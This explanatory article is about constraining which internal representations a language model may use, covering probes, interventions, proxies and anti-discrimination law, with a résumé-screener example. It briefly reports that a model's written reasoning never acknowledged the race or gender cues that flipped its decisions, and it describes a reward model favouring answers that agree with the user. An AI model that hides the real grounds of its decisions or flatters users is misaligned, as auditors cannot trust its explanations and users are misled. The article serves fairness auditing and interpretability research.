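# Restricting which internal representations a language model may use for a given inference

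## What it means to restrict the use of an internal representation

Restricting the use of an internal representation means letting a model hold information about a person or situation while preventing it from using that information in particular judgements. The restriction applies to the computation between input and output, so it differs from deleting the information from the input or requiring equal results across groups. The idea draws on anti-discrimination law and privacy research, where rules about the use of information are common, and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

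Suppose an employer uses a language model to score résumés and draft letters to applicants. The score determines who gets an interview. The model reads a résumé from Margaret Hill, who attended a women's college. Either her first name or the college is enough to infer that she is probably a woman. The employer wants sex to play no part in the score, but using it in the letter is harmless and useful, because the letter should open with "Dear Ms Hill". Here, sex is the protected property, the score is the specified inference, and the rule that keeps sex out of the score is a constraint. The college is a proxy, meaning something other than sex that carries information about sex.

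*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case of a screener that may represent gender but should not base its decision on it. In another of the paper's cases, a reward model (a model that grades answers during another model's training) may detect that an answer agrees with the user but should not prefer the answer for that reason.

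There is evidence that sex affects such judgements, in some experiments favouring men and in others women. A constraint that bars sex from the score forbids both effects. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, completed 2,484 anonymised résumés in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five language models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in descriptive wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women), and where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*,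 found that models favoured women over men and Black over White candidates, with interview rates up to 12 percentage points apart, once the prompt included realistic details about the company.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then computes new lists, called activations, from the ones it receives. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested a model with 48 layers on mortgage applications. Each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so the last token's activations contain information from the whole application. The readout is the part of the model that turns the activations at a chosen layer into the output of interest, such as the score.

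Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that at some layer the model represents each résumé with two numbers, one for sex and one for experience. A résumé from a woman with five years of experience has the activation (3, 5), and one from a man with the same experience has (1, 5).

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Here it can simply answer "woman" when the sex number is above 2. A concept direction is the direction in which activations move when the property changes. The usual way to find one, as Karvonen and Marks describe it, is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Here this difference of means is (3, 5) − (1, 5) = (2, 0), so moving along it changes the sex number but not the experience number.

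Two screeners can receive the same activations and score them differently. Screener A computes its score as 10 × the experience number, so Margaret, with activation (3, 5), and a man with activation (1, 5) both get 50 points. Screener B computes 10 × the experience number − 5 × the sex number, so Margaret gets 35 and the man gets 45. The probe works equally well on both screeners because it reads only the activations, which are the same.

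A researcher can tell the screeners apart by changing Margaret's activation from (3, 5) to (1, 5) and watching the score. Screener A's score stays at 50, while Screener B's rises from 35 to 45. This intervention shifts the activation along the concept direction. Karvonen and Marks list two others. One removes the activation's component along that direction, which would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5), a value that no résumé in the example produces. The other sets the component to a fixed value, such as the midpoint between the groups, which gives (2, 5).

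A separate readout for the letter writes "Ms" when the sex number is above 2 and "Mr" otherwise. The constraint requires the score to behave like Screener A's while the letter still uses the sex number. In real models, however, a concept direction usually spreads over many numbers and can overlap with directions for things the employer does care about, and probes make mistakes.

### Containing, encoding, relying and unequal outcomes

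In disputes about biased models, people often conflate four claims, each of which can be true without the next. An input contains a property if someone could infer the property from it. A model encodes the property if a probe can recover it from the activations. A model relies on the property if changing the model's representation of it, and nothing else, would change the output. Outcomes are unequal if groups get different results on average.

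A résumé can contain a property that the model does not encode. Margaret's college might be so small that it hardly appeared in the training data, in which case a local recruiter would recognise it as a women's college but the model would not. Chen and Xiao (2026) come close to measuring this in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote cues to ethnic or cultural background into 600 résumés, added 20 without cues, and asked nine open-weight models to name the background. With explicit cues, every model succeeded every time. With faint cues, the success rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 depending on the model, although the cue was in the text each time. This is only suggestive, because a model can encode something that it does not report. Keita and colleagues found a similar gap. Four models identified the study's Native American versions in only 48% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could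 not tell.

Screener A is a case of encoding without relying. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a real one, in which a probe could tell whether the name at the end of a message was a man's or a woman's with an accuracy of 0.717, yet the name had no effect on what the model wrote. This is unsurprising, because training on general text favours representing sex whether or not a later task calls for it, since sex helps to predict the next pronoun.

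Interpretability researchers learned the distinction between encoding a property and using it from work on grammar. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argued that a model can encode a linguistic property incidentally, so a successful probe does not show that the model needs the property for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removed the property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a probe's performance is not correlated with the property's importance to the task. However, a model can't use what it doesn't encode, because computation can't add information about sex that the activations lacked. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) accordingly treats being readable as necessary but not sufficient for a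 property to be used.

An auditor is most likely to miss reliance on an attribute when it doesn't produce unequal outcomes. Suppose Screener B receives a pool in which the women average six years of experience and the men five. The women's average score is 60 − 15 = 45, and the men's is 50 − 5 = 45. The averages match, but every woman scores ten points less than a man with the same experience. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) looked for this pattern in models that score résumés. In 6 of 120 test cases, the direct effect of sex or race roughly cancelled the effect that passed through qualifications, names and addresses.

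A company could use information about its customers while deliberately keeping its decisions uncorrelated with that information. The retailer Target drew criticism in 2012 for predicting from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and sending them advertisements for baby products. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, imagine a retailer that hides this practice by also sending the advertisements to people who are not pregnant and who rarely look at its marketing. Pregnancy is then no longer correlated with receiving the advertisements, but the retailer still uses its predictions to target pregnant customers.

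Outcomes can also differ when the model does not rely on the property. If the women in Screener A's pool average four years of experience and the men five, their average scores are 40 and 50. Yu and colleagues found that in 6 of their 120 cases, the gap arose only through education and experience.

Lending gives an example in which leaving the property out helps cause the disparity. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues examined 79,251 loans from a platform whose underwriting model excludes race and gender. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. The lender kept its risk scores private, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, again without race and gender. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending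 to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but they say it would also break fair lending law. Constraints on use are therefore likely to leave some disparities in place.

### Why deleting the field fails

Deleting the name, the title and any field marked "sex" may not keep sex out of the score, because other words can still indicate it. Amazon tried a similar fix on a recruiting tool that it began building in 2014, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that included the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the programs would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also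 favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

Language models can draw on many more such cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave language models résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models inferred gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect, mostly from hobbies and activities. In hiring tests on 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men did best. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers (building custom PCs for men, baking for women), so an ordinary résumé may reveal less.

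A résumé's wording can reveal the applicant's sex even when the listed hobbies don't. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered job titles. A simple classifier based only on which words occur could still tell the two sets apart, because the models had used slightly different neutral words. Similarly, if a second model scores Margaret from her letter, other words besides "Ms" may reveal her sex.

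Colleges are harder still, since an employer has good reason to read about education. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, listing membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black university or a mostly White one of comparable standing. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black universities. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of sex or race on the score in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state that property. "Direct" means only that the effect did not pass through the qualifications, names and addresses in their analysis. The résumé was the models' only input, so the effect must have come through something in it.

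An employer could delete every cue, but that would remove much of the résumé and might achieve nothing. Chen and Xiao's models could identify ethnic background from the résumés in about three quarters of cases, but any common effect on their suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

### Use and knowledge

Datta and colleagues argue that a privacy rule can require a company's systems to "simulate ignorance" of a customer's pregnancy, either by not inferring it or by making sure that the inference does not affect decisions. Nobody can guarantee that a company with detailed records will be unable to make the inference. A retailer complies if it picks advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, even if its data would reveal that a customer is pregnant. Datta and colleagues think a rule against that retailer would be too strict to enforce, since correlations of this kind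 are everywhere.

A rule that a model may not represent a property at all would require erasure, which means editing the activations so that a stated class of probes can no longer recover the property. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that does this for all linear classifiers, the simplest kind of probe. Erasure is appealing because a model can't use information that is gone. The paper also points out that it is often vague what it means for a model to "use" a concept, and a rule against use has to define the term before anyone can enforce it.

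But erasure removes the information for every later use. Setting everyone's sex number to 2 makes Screener B fair, since Margaret and the man with equal experience now both get 40, but it also removes the information needed to choose between "Ms" and "Mr" in the letter. Fel and colleagues give a more serious example. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it on those grounds, so erasing the information about harmfulness would disable the refusal.

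Compliance with a rule against use is harder to check. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can tell that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. Keita and colleagues swapped names in the input, which gives some evidence, but a name also signals education, income and citizenship, so the swap changes more than sex. An auditor can't rely on the model's own explanations either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the demographic cue, and its written reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Equal results don't prove compliance, since Tripathy and Buckmann's model approved Black and White applicants at equal rates while the difference between its activations for the two groups grew through nearly all of its layers. These problems are the reasons for working on the activations directly.

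### The order of the work

To restrict how a model uses a representation, people first choose the protected property, the inference it may not influence and the proxies that count. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to human experts and automate only the detection and repair. Researchers then need a definition of "use" that they can measure. One option is to say that a model uses a property when part of its computation is both associated with the property and influential on the output. Next, they locate the property in the model's activations and intervene to test whether the specified inference relies on it. If it does, they can edit the activations while the model runs or train the model with a penalty on reliance. They have to keep checking the result, because training can move the property to a different direction or into a form that the original probe no longer reads.

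## Choosing the protected properties and the inferences they are barred from

A constraint must name a property and an inference, and nothing inside the model determines which ones to choose. Employers, lenders and regulators usually start from the law that covers the decision. They can also consider the customs of the setting where a person disclosed the information, or ask the people the decision affects. These sources produce different lists, with some overlap.

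### What the law lists

American law protects different properties for different kinds of decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to decide on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes add disability, genetic information and, for people aged 40 or over, age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, includes marital status and income from public assistance but not disability. A bank that used one language model both to hire staff and to assess borrowers would therefore need a different constraint for each task.

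These statutes apply even when the property is a good predictor. Hellman (2025) notes in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that the law restricts the use of race and sex even though they help predict whether someone will repay a loan or succeed in a job. So training a model to predict well will not make it comply, and may make it less likely to.

US law also distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected property) from disparate impact (applying a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group). Hellman explains that disparate impact is considerably easier to justify. A constraint on which representations a model may use resembles the rule against disparate treatment, because both concern the grounds of a decision rather than its results. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but the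 order did not change the ban on disparate treatment.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a different list. Article 9 restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list because EU law covers them in separate directives on equal treatment at work. A specification for the résumé screener copied from Article 9 would therefore protect union membership but not sex or age.

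Article 9 governs the handling of information, so it can also apply before anyone makes a decision. The leading case on indirect disclosure is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the official's partner. A reader can often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data, because the protection would otherwise lose its effect.

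On that reasoning, a résumé that mentions volunteering for a parish contains sensitive data about religion. But language models can deduce so much from ordinary text that little may remain outside the category. "In the age of AI, everything can become relevant," as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) puts it.

The European Commission came close to reversing the ruling. According to the news site PYMNTS, a draft of its 2025 proposal to simplify digital law limited the stronger protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact, and excluded facts inferred by comparison or deduction. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a health clinic. Under the draft, the company could have inferred a health condition and kept it on record for promotion decisions.

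The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The 2022 ruling stands for now, but other changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the European Parliament.

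The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by banning certain inferences outright. Nobody may use an AI system to infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face or a voice, with narrow exceptions for labelling datasets and for law enforcement. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The ban does not cover a model that infers religion from a résumé's text, because text is not biometric data.

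The Act also permits some processing of sensitive data, since an auditor who does not know applicants' ethnic origin will struggle to check whether a model uses it. Originally only providers of high-risk systems had this permission, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that deploy them and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data to find and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must also restrict access to the data, share it with nobody and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. An employer that buys a résumé screener can therefore test it for ethnic bias more easily than before, although the Act's main rules for recruitment systems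 do not start until 2 December 2027.

The law is a good starting point mainly because legislatures chose these lists in public and courts enforce them. But the lists have gaps (none of those above includes body weight), and they rarely specify how else a model may use a protected property that it must keep out of the decision.

### The norms of a setting

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), helps with that second problem. According to the theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and privacy suffers when the information flows in ways that break those norms. The theory describes a flow by whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality.

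Suppose an employee tells her company's personnel office that she is pregnant so that it can arrange her leave. Payroll needs the information too, but passing it to the panel that decides promotions would break the norms under which she shared it, even though it stays within the company. So a list of sensitive properties also needs to specify which uses of each one are barred.

One language model may do the work of the personnel office, payroll and the promotion panel, so rules have to specify the inference instead of the recipient. For example, pregnancy may inform the leave calculation but not the promotion score. Datta and colleagues add that rules about information flows fail against statistical inference, since a retailer like Target can predict pregnancies from shopping histories it obtained properly. Contextual integrity can still help people decide which uses to restrict, even if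 they need another method to enforce the decision.

Customs can also be bad. Employers once routinely asked women whether they planned to marry. Nissenbaum replies that people should judge a custom by how well it serves the purposes and values of its setting, but they may disagree about those as well. Some settings are also too new to have customs. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness and later asks it for career advice may or may not want the advice to take the illness into account.

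### Asking people which inputs are fair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports an autumn 2017 survey of 576 Americans about COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. Of the participants, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other 380 came from a survey firm and roughly matched the census. Participants read that judges in a Florida county used such a program for bail decisions. They then rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each kind came with an example question, such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?"

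The table shows the share of the Mechanical Turk sample that rated each input fair (5 to 7) or unfair (1 to 3). The rest were neutral.

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
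| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

In the survey about bail decisions, a majority of respondents objected to five of the ten inputs. None of the five was race or sex, so a list of protected properties taken from discrimination law would have left them all in place. Respondents objected most to education, which is one of the first things an employer reads on a résumé. This fits the idea that norms about which inputs are acceptable depend on the setting, but the survey covered only bail, so it can't confirm it.

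Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked participants to rate each input on eight considerations, including its relevance, its reliability, whether people can change it by choice and whether it causes the outcome. Relevance had the strongest effect, with each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgement by 2.47. Whether an input harms protected groups and whether membership of such a group causes the input had no significant effect.

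The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a participant's eight ratings whether they would call the input fair. It was right about 88% of the time on the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% on the other. Since one set of weights worked for most people, the researchers concluded that participants reasoned about fairness in similar ways and disagreed mainly about the facts. People might disagree, for example, about whether a dangerous neighbourhood makes a defendant more likely to breach bail, and better data could settle many such disputes.

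This may be too hopeful. The same people supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who dislikes an input may call it irrelevant for that reason. In a separate pilot survey that didn't mention fairness, participants rated the eight considerations much the same way, so the fairness question itself probably didn't distort the answers. But views about fairness that people already held could still have affected their ratings.

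The weight that people put on relevance is also a reason not to let surveys replace discrimination law, which protects people from the use of race and sex even where these predict the outcome. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that found six studies of input features, reports that respondents objected more to the use of race and political affiliation than to the use of age and health. US federal employment law, however, protects older and disabled workers but gives employees of private companies no general protection for their politics.

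Another weakness of such surveys is that the researchers choose the inputs. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, instead let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting principles of conduct are too broad to determine whether a screener may use an applicant's college.

### Who decides when people disagree

The Mechanical Turk sample was split almost evenly on whether using personality is fair. Turning such percentages into a rule requires a threshold. Excluding every input that more than half of the sample called unfair would remove five of the ten, while a threshold of 65% would remove three. The choice of sample also matters, since the odds of a "fair" judgement were 1.54 times as high in the sample that resembled the census.

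Counting votes also gives the same weight to people who will never face a bail hearing as to those who will. A rule that the majority may find only mildly distasteful harms a defendant whose brother has a criminal record. Giving defendants a veto would not solve the problem, because victims and neighbours also have a stake in bail decisions.

Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), suggests that organisations that decide by algorithm should justify their systems by principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept. "Most people do not mind" would fail that test, and so would an appeal to one religion's teaching. Critics of public reason reply that somebody still has to decide whose objections are reasonable.

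A workable compromise is to treat legal protections as a minimum that surveys and deliberation can add to but not reduce. A court system might then exclude family criminal history because most people find its use unfair, but it could not allow the use of race even if most people found that fair.

### Whether drawing the inference is itself a wrong

If we constrain only how information is used, we assume that the harm comes from acting on it. Some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it, which they call doxastic wronging. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for months. At a reception, wine spills on their sleeve. Their spouse smells it later and concludes that they have been drinking again. The spouse has good evidence, but the belief still hurts, and it seems natural to want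 an apology for it.

Tamar Gendler discussed a case in 2011 that is closer to statistical prediction. The Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club when a White woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building were staff, so her guess had statistical support. If beliefs can wrong people, she would have wronged Franklin even if she had said nothing.

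In *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. One common objection to the idea is that beliefs should follow the evidence, and people can't just choose to believe something else because the truth would offend. Georgi Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that the beliefs in the troubling examples usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence, for instance because someone leaps from a statistic about a group to a conclusion about one member. If so, no separate moral duty about belief is needed. The dispute is therefore about whether any belief is still morally wrong when the evidence for it is impeccable and it has no consequences.

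It is doubtful that an activation encoding Margaret's sex is a belief, and an employer who never looks at the activations has formed no belief about her. A privacy argument avoids this difficulty. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that someone can violate a person's privacy by inferring a private fact from information that the person made public. On those grounds, an applicant could object to a system that infers his sexual orientation, even if the system doesn't use it to score him.

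Drafters can partly answer this objection by barring more inferences. If the model may not state or record an applicant's sexual orientation, no recruiter will learn it from the model. Anyone who considers the encoding itself a wrong would have to demand its erasure. Erasing sexual orientation would do little harm to a résumé screener's work, which doesn't require the information, but erasing sex would spoil the letters.

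### Defining the categories

To test a constraint, researchers need to label each résumé, and naming a property such as "race" does not specify how to assign the labels. The labels can depend heavily on how a form asks the question. In the COMPAS survey sample that was meant to resemble the census, 71% of participants described themselves as Caucasian, compared with 61% of the population, and too few described themselves as Hispanic. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspect that this happened because the question allowed only one answer, so people who were both Caucasian and Hispanic had to choose.

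Broad labels can hide differences in treatment. Until 2024 the US government's standard for statistics counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. A test that used those labels would miss that a model marked down applicants with Iranian names, because it would average their scores with those of everyone else in the White category. Even within a well-chosen category, names and dialects may signal race to a model in different ways.

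Sex needs a definition too. An applicant who uses the title "Mx" may fit neither "male" nor "female". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates on the basis of sex under Title VII. A company that tests only whether its model treats men and women alike could pass that test and still break the law. The company also has to decide whether "sex" means what the applicant states or what the résumé suggests. What the résumé suggests matters for the score because the model has no other information about sex, but a stated title should take precedence in the letter.

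Combinations of properties need separate attention. Suppose a screener gives equally qualified applicants these scores:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants | 46 | 54 |
| White applicants | 54 | 46 |

If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average 50, and so do Black and White applicants. Testing sex or race alone therefore shows no average effect, yet a Black woman scores eight points lower than a Black man or a White woman. In 1976 a federal court refused to let Black women sue General Motors for discriminating against Black women in particular. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised that ruling in the 1989 article that introduced the term "intersectionality".

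Testing every combination is impractical. Two sexes, the seven ethnic categories of the current US standard and three age bands already make 42 groups, so a test set of 2,000 résumés would average fewer than 50 per group. The specification should name the combinations that matter most.

### The user's stated opinion

Some protected properties, such as a user's opinion, are unrelated to demographic groups. Suppose a student asks a model to check a proof and adds that she is sure the third step is correct. Her opinion should not affect the verdict on that step, but it may well affect the rest of the answer, since the model can use it to explain any mistake there more tactfully and at greater length.

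A student who asks a model to check her answer gains nothing if it repeats her own view, which is enough to justify barring the model from using her opinion in the check. Opinions are hard to define as a protected property because people often state them together with evidence. If an engineer writes "I think the battery is dead, it measured two volts," the model should use the measurement but not her conclusion. The constraint should not cover preferences either. If a user says that he likes short sentences, a model drafting his speech should write short sentences.

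### A specification in five fields

A short form is enough to record these decisions. The example below is for an American employer that uses the résumé screener, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Protected property and categories | Sex as the résumé suggests it: woman, man, non-binary or unclear. Includes signs that an applicant is gay or transgender. Tests cover sex alone and sex combined with ethnic origin. |
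| Barred inference | The score from 0 to 100, and any invitation or rejection that follows from it. |
| Permitted inferences | The title and pronouns in letters to the applicant. Labels for bias audits, which recruiters cannot see. |
| Population and setting | Applicants for the employer's office jobs, with résumés in English. The form applies to one version of the model and to the prompt that recruiters actually use. |
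| Tolerance and exceptions | A change in the model's representation of sex alone may move the score by at most 1 point on average in each tested group, and by at most 3 points for any applicant. The head of compliance may grant exceptions in writing before a vacancy opens. Recruiters may not. |

The form should include the prompt because it can change the result. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps once they added realistic details about the company. There is a limit for individual applicants because an average can hide effects that cancel out, as in the table of scores above. Someone whose score is close to the cut-off can lose an interview over even a one-point change, so the employer may also want to count how many invitations change.

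Exceptions will be rare. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex where the job genuinely depends on it, as when a theatre casts an actress. It doesn't allow this for race, so the compliance officer could not grant this kind of exception on a form for race.

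## Deciding which proxies fall under the constraint

The sample form limits how much the model's representation of sex may change the score. It leaves open whether the screener may mark Margaret down for attending a women's college, which it could do without inferring that she is a woman. Barring the use of sex has little effect if the employer allows every proxy for it.

Barring every proxy also fails, because it would leave a résumé screener with almost nothing to score. Gamal (2026) notes in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* that nearly every input to an algorithm correlates with race in some way, and much the same is true of the contents of a résumé and sex. Somebody therefore has to decide which correlated facts the constraint covers, and courts and scholars have proposed several tests.

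### How strongly the feature tracks the property

The simplest test covers any feature that correlates strongly enough with the protected property. It works best when the feature sorts people almost exactly as the property would, since deciding by either then gives nearly the same results. Gamal discusses *Williams v. Dart*, in which the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, kept people in jail after judges had granted them bail. He based his decisions on their charges, previous arrests and neighbourhoods, and four in five of the more than eighty people he held were Black. A federal appeals court let their claim of intentional discrimination proceed, reasoning that such criteria can allow racial targeting "with almost surgical precision".

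The strength of a feature's correlation with sex doesn't settle whether the constraint should cover it. Grip strength predicts sex better than most facts on a résumé, but a removal firm has good reason to test it. Attendance at a women's college is an obvious proxy, yet its correlation with sex can be weak. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 applicants are women and that 20 of them, but no men, attended women's colleges. Attendance then identifies a woman with certainty, but its correlation with sex across the pool is only about 0.045, where 1 is a perfect match, because most of the women didn't attend such a college. Any cut-off low enough to exclude attendance would also exclude much of the rest of the résumé.

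The opposite extreme is to require a perfect match, but hardly any feature would count as a proxy by that standard. Gamal criticises Justice Clarence Thomas for arguing in 2023 that laws to help freed slaves after the Civil War were race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves.

### Whether it predicts only through the property

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower test in 2020, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected property. Hellman retells their example, in which the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease.

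To illustrate the test, suppose 40% of people with the gene make a claim and 10% of people without it do, whether or not they belong to the group. If 90% of members have the gene, 37% of members will claim, so membership seems to predict claims very well. But once the insurer knows who has the gene, membership adds nothing, because it predicted claims only through its correlation with the gene.

Hellman's counterexample to Prince and Schwarcz's test is a bank whose algorithm uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. The algorithm has no data on race, but it disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. Many people would call the postcode a proxy for race here. The test doesn't count it as one, because the postcode also reflects income and wealth, and would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. A feature that carries even a little useful information of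 its own can therefore fall outside the test's definition of a proxy.

Hellman once proposed a historical test that handles postcodes better, and the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a similar one. Both tests depend on whether past discrimination explains the link between the feature and the property. It plausibly does for postcodes in segregated cities. But both tests miss the support group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

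### Why the decision-maker chose it

Under US constitutional law, whether a rule that never mentions race or sex counts as discrimination depends on its purpose. Oklahoma once exempted people from its literacy test for voters if their ancestors had been entitled to vote before the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race. The exemption never mentioned race, but its purpose was to keep Black people from voting. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a lifetime preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would be sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it because it would hurt women, rather than despite knowing that it would.

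A trained model has no purposes of this kind. Nobody at Amazon programmed its recruiting tool to penalise graduates of women's colleges, so by this test attending one was not a proxy for sex. The test would also exclude almost every other feature that a model learns without anyone specifying it.

Purpose is nevertheless central to current federal enforcement. On 29 July 2025 Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, sent all federal agencies a memorandum, the Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*. She wrote that a neutral criterion becomes an unlawful proxy when an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected property, or uses it to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Her examples included asking job applicants to show "cultural competence" and recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition.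 She also ruled out first-generation status (being the first in one's family to go to college) when chosen to favour a racial group, and suggested academic merit or financial hardship instead. She described her recommendations as non-binding.

The memorandum goes further than *Feeney*. The Court made purpose necessary for this kind of discrimination, but Hellman points out that the law is unclear on whether it is also sufficient.

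The Justice Department has since made similar accusations against several universities. The Associated Press' *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026) reports that the department accused Duke in August 2026 of using personal essays and first-generation status as stand-ins for race. Open Campus' *As Duke reviews federal discrimination claims some worry the university might overcomply* (2026) reports that the findings also name eligibility for Pell Grants, which are federal aid for poorer students. Pell eligibility measures financial hardship, which is what Bondi had recommended, so under a purpose test the same criterion can be lawful at one school and unlawful at another.

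In October the Justice Department announced findings against UCLA's law school. *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports the department's claim that staff told applicants how to reveal their race in essays. UCLA said it was confident in its process. The department had already made findings against the medical schools of Yale, UCLA and UC Davis, and said it would sue if settlement talks failed (Justice Department, 2026). Courts may disagree with the department's conclusions.

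Higher Ed Dive reported in August 2025 that a federal judge had struck down other guidance from the administration, the Education Department's February document on diversity programmes. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies cannot use memoranda to change the protections in the Constitution or in federal and state law.

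An American employer should therefore record why each proxy is on its list. Under the memorandum, the employer can probably defend keeping postcodes out of the score more easily if its purpose is to prevent race from affecting the score than if its purpose is to hire more Black applicants.

### Whether it has a justification of its own

Fluency in Spanish is closely correlated with Hispanic origin, but a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients needs staff who can talk to them. Under a test of independent justification, the clinic may consider fluency when hiring nurses, however strong the correlation is.

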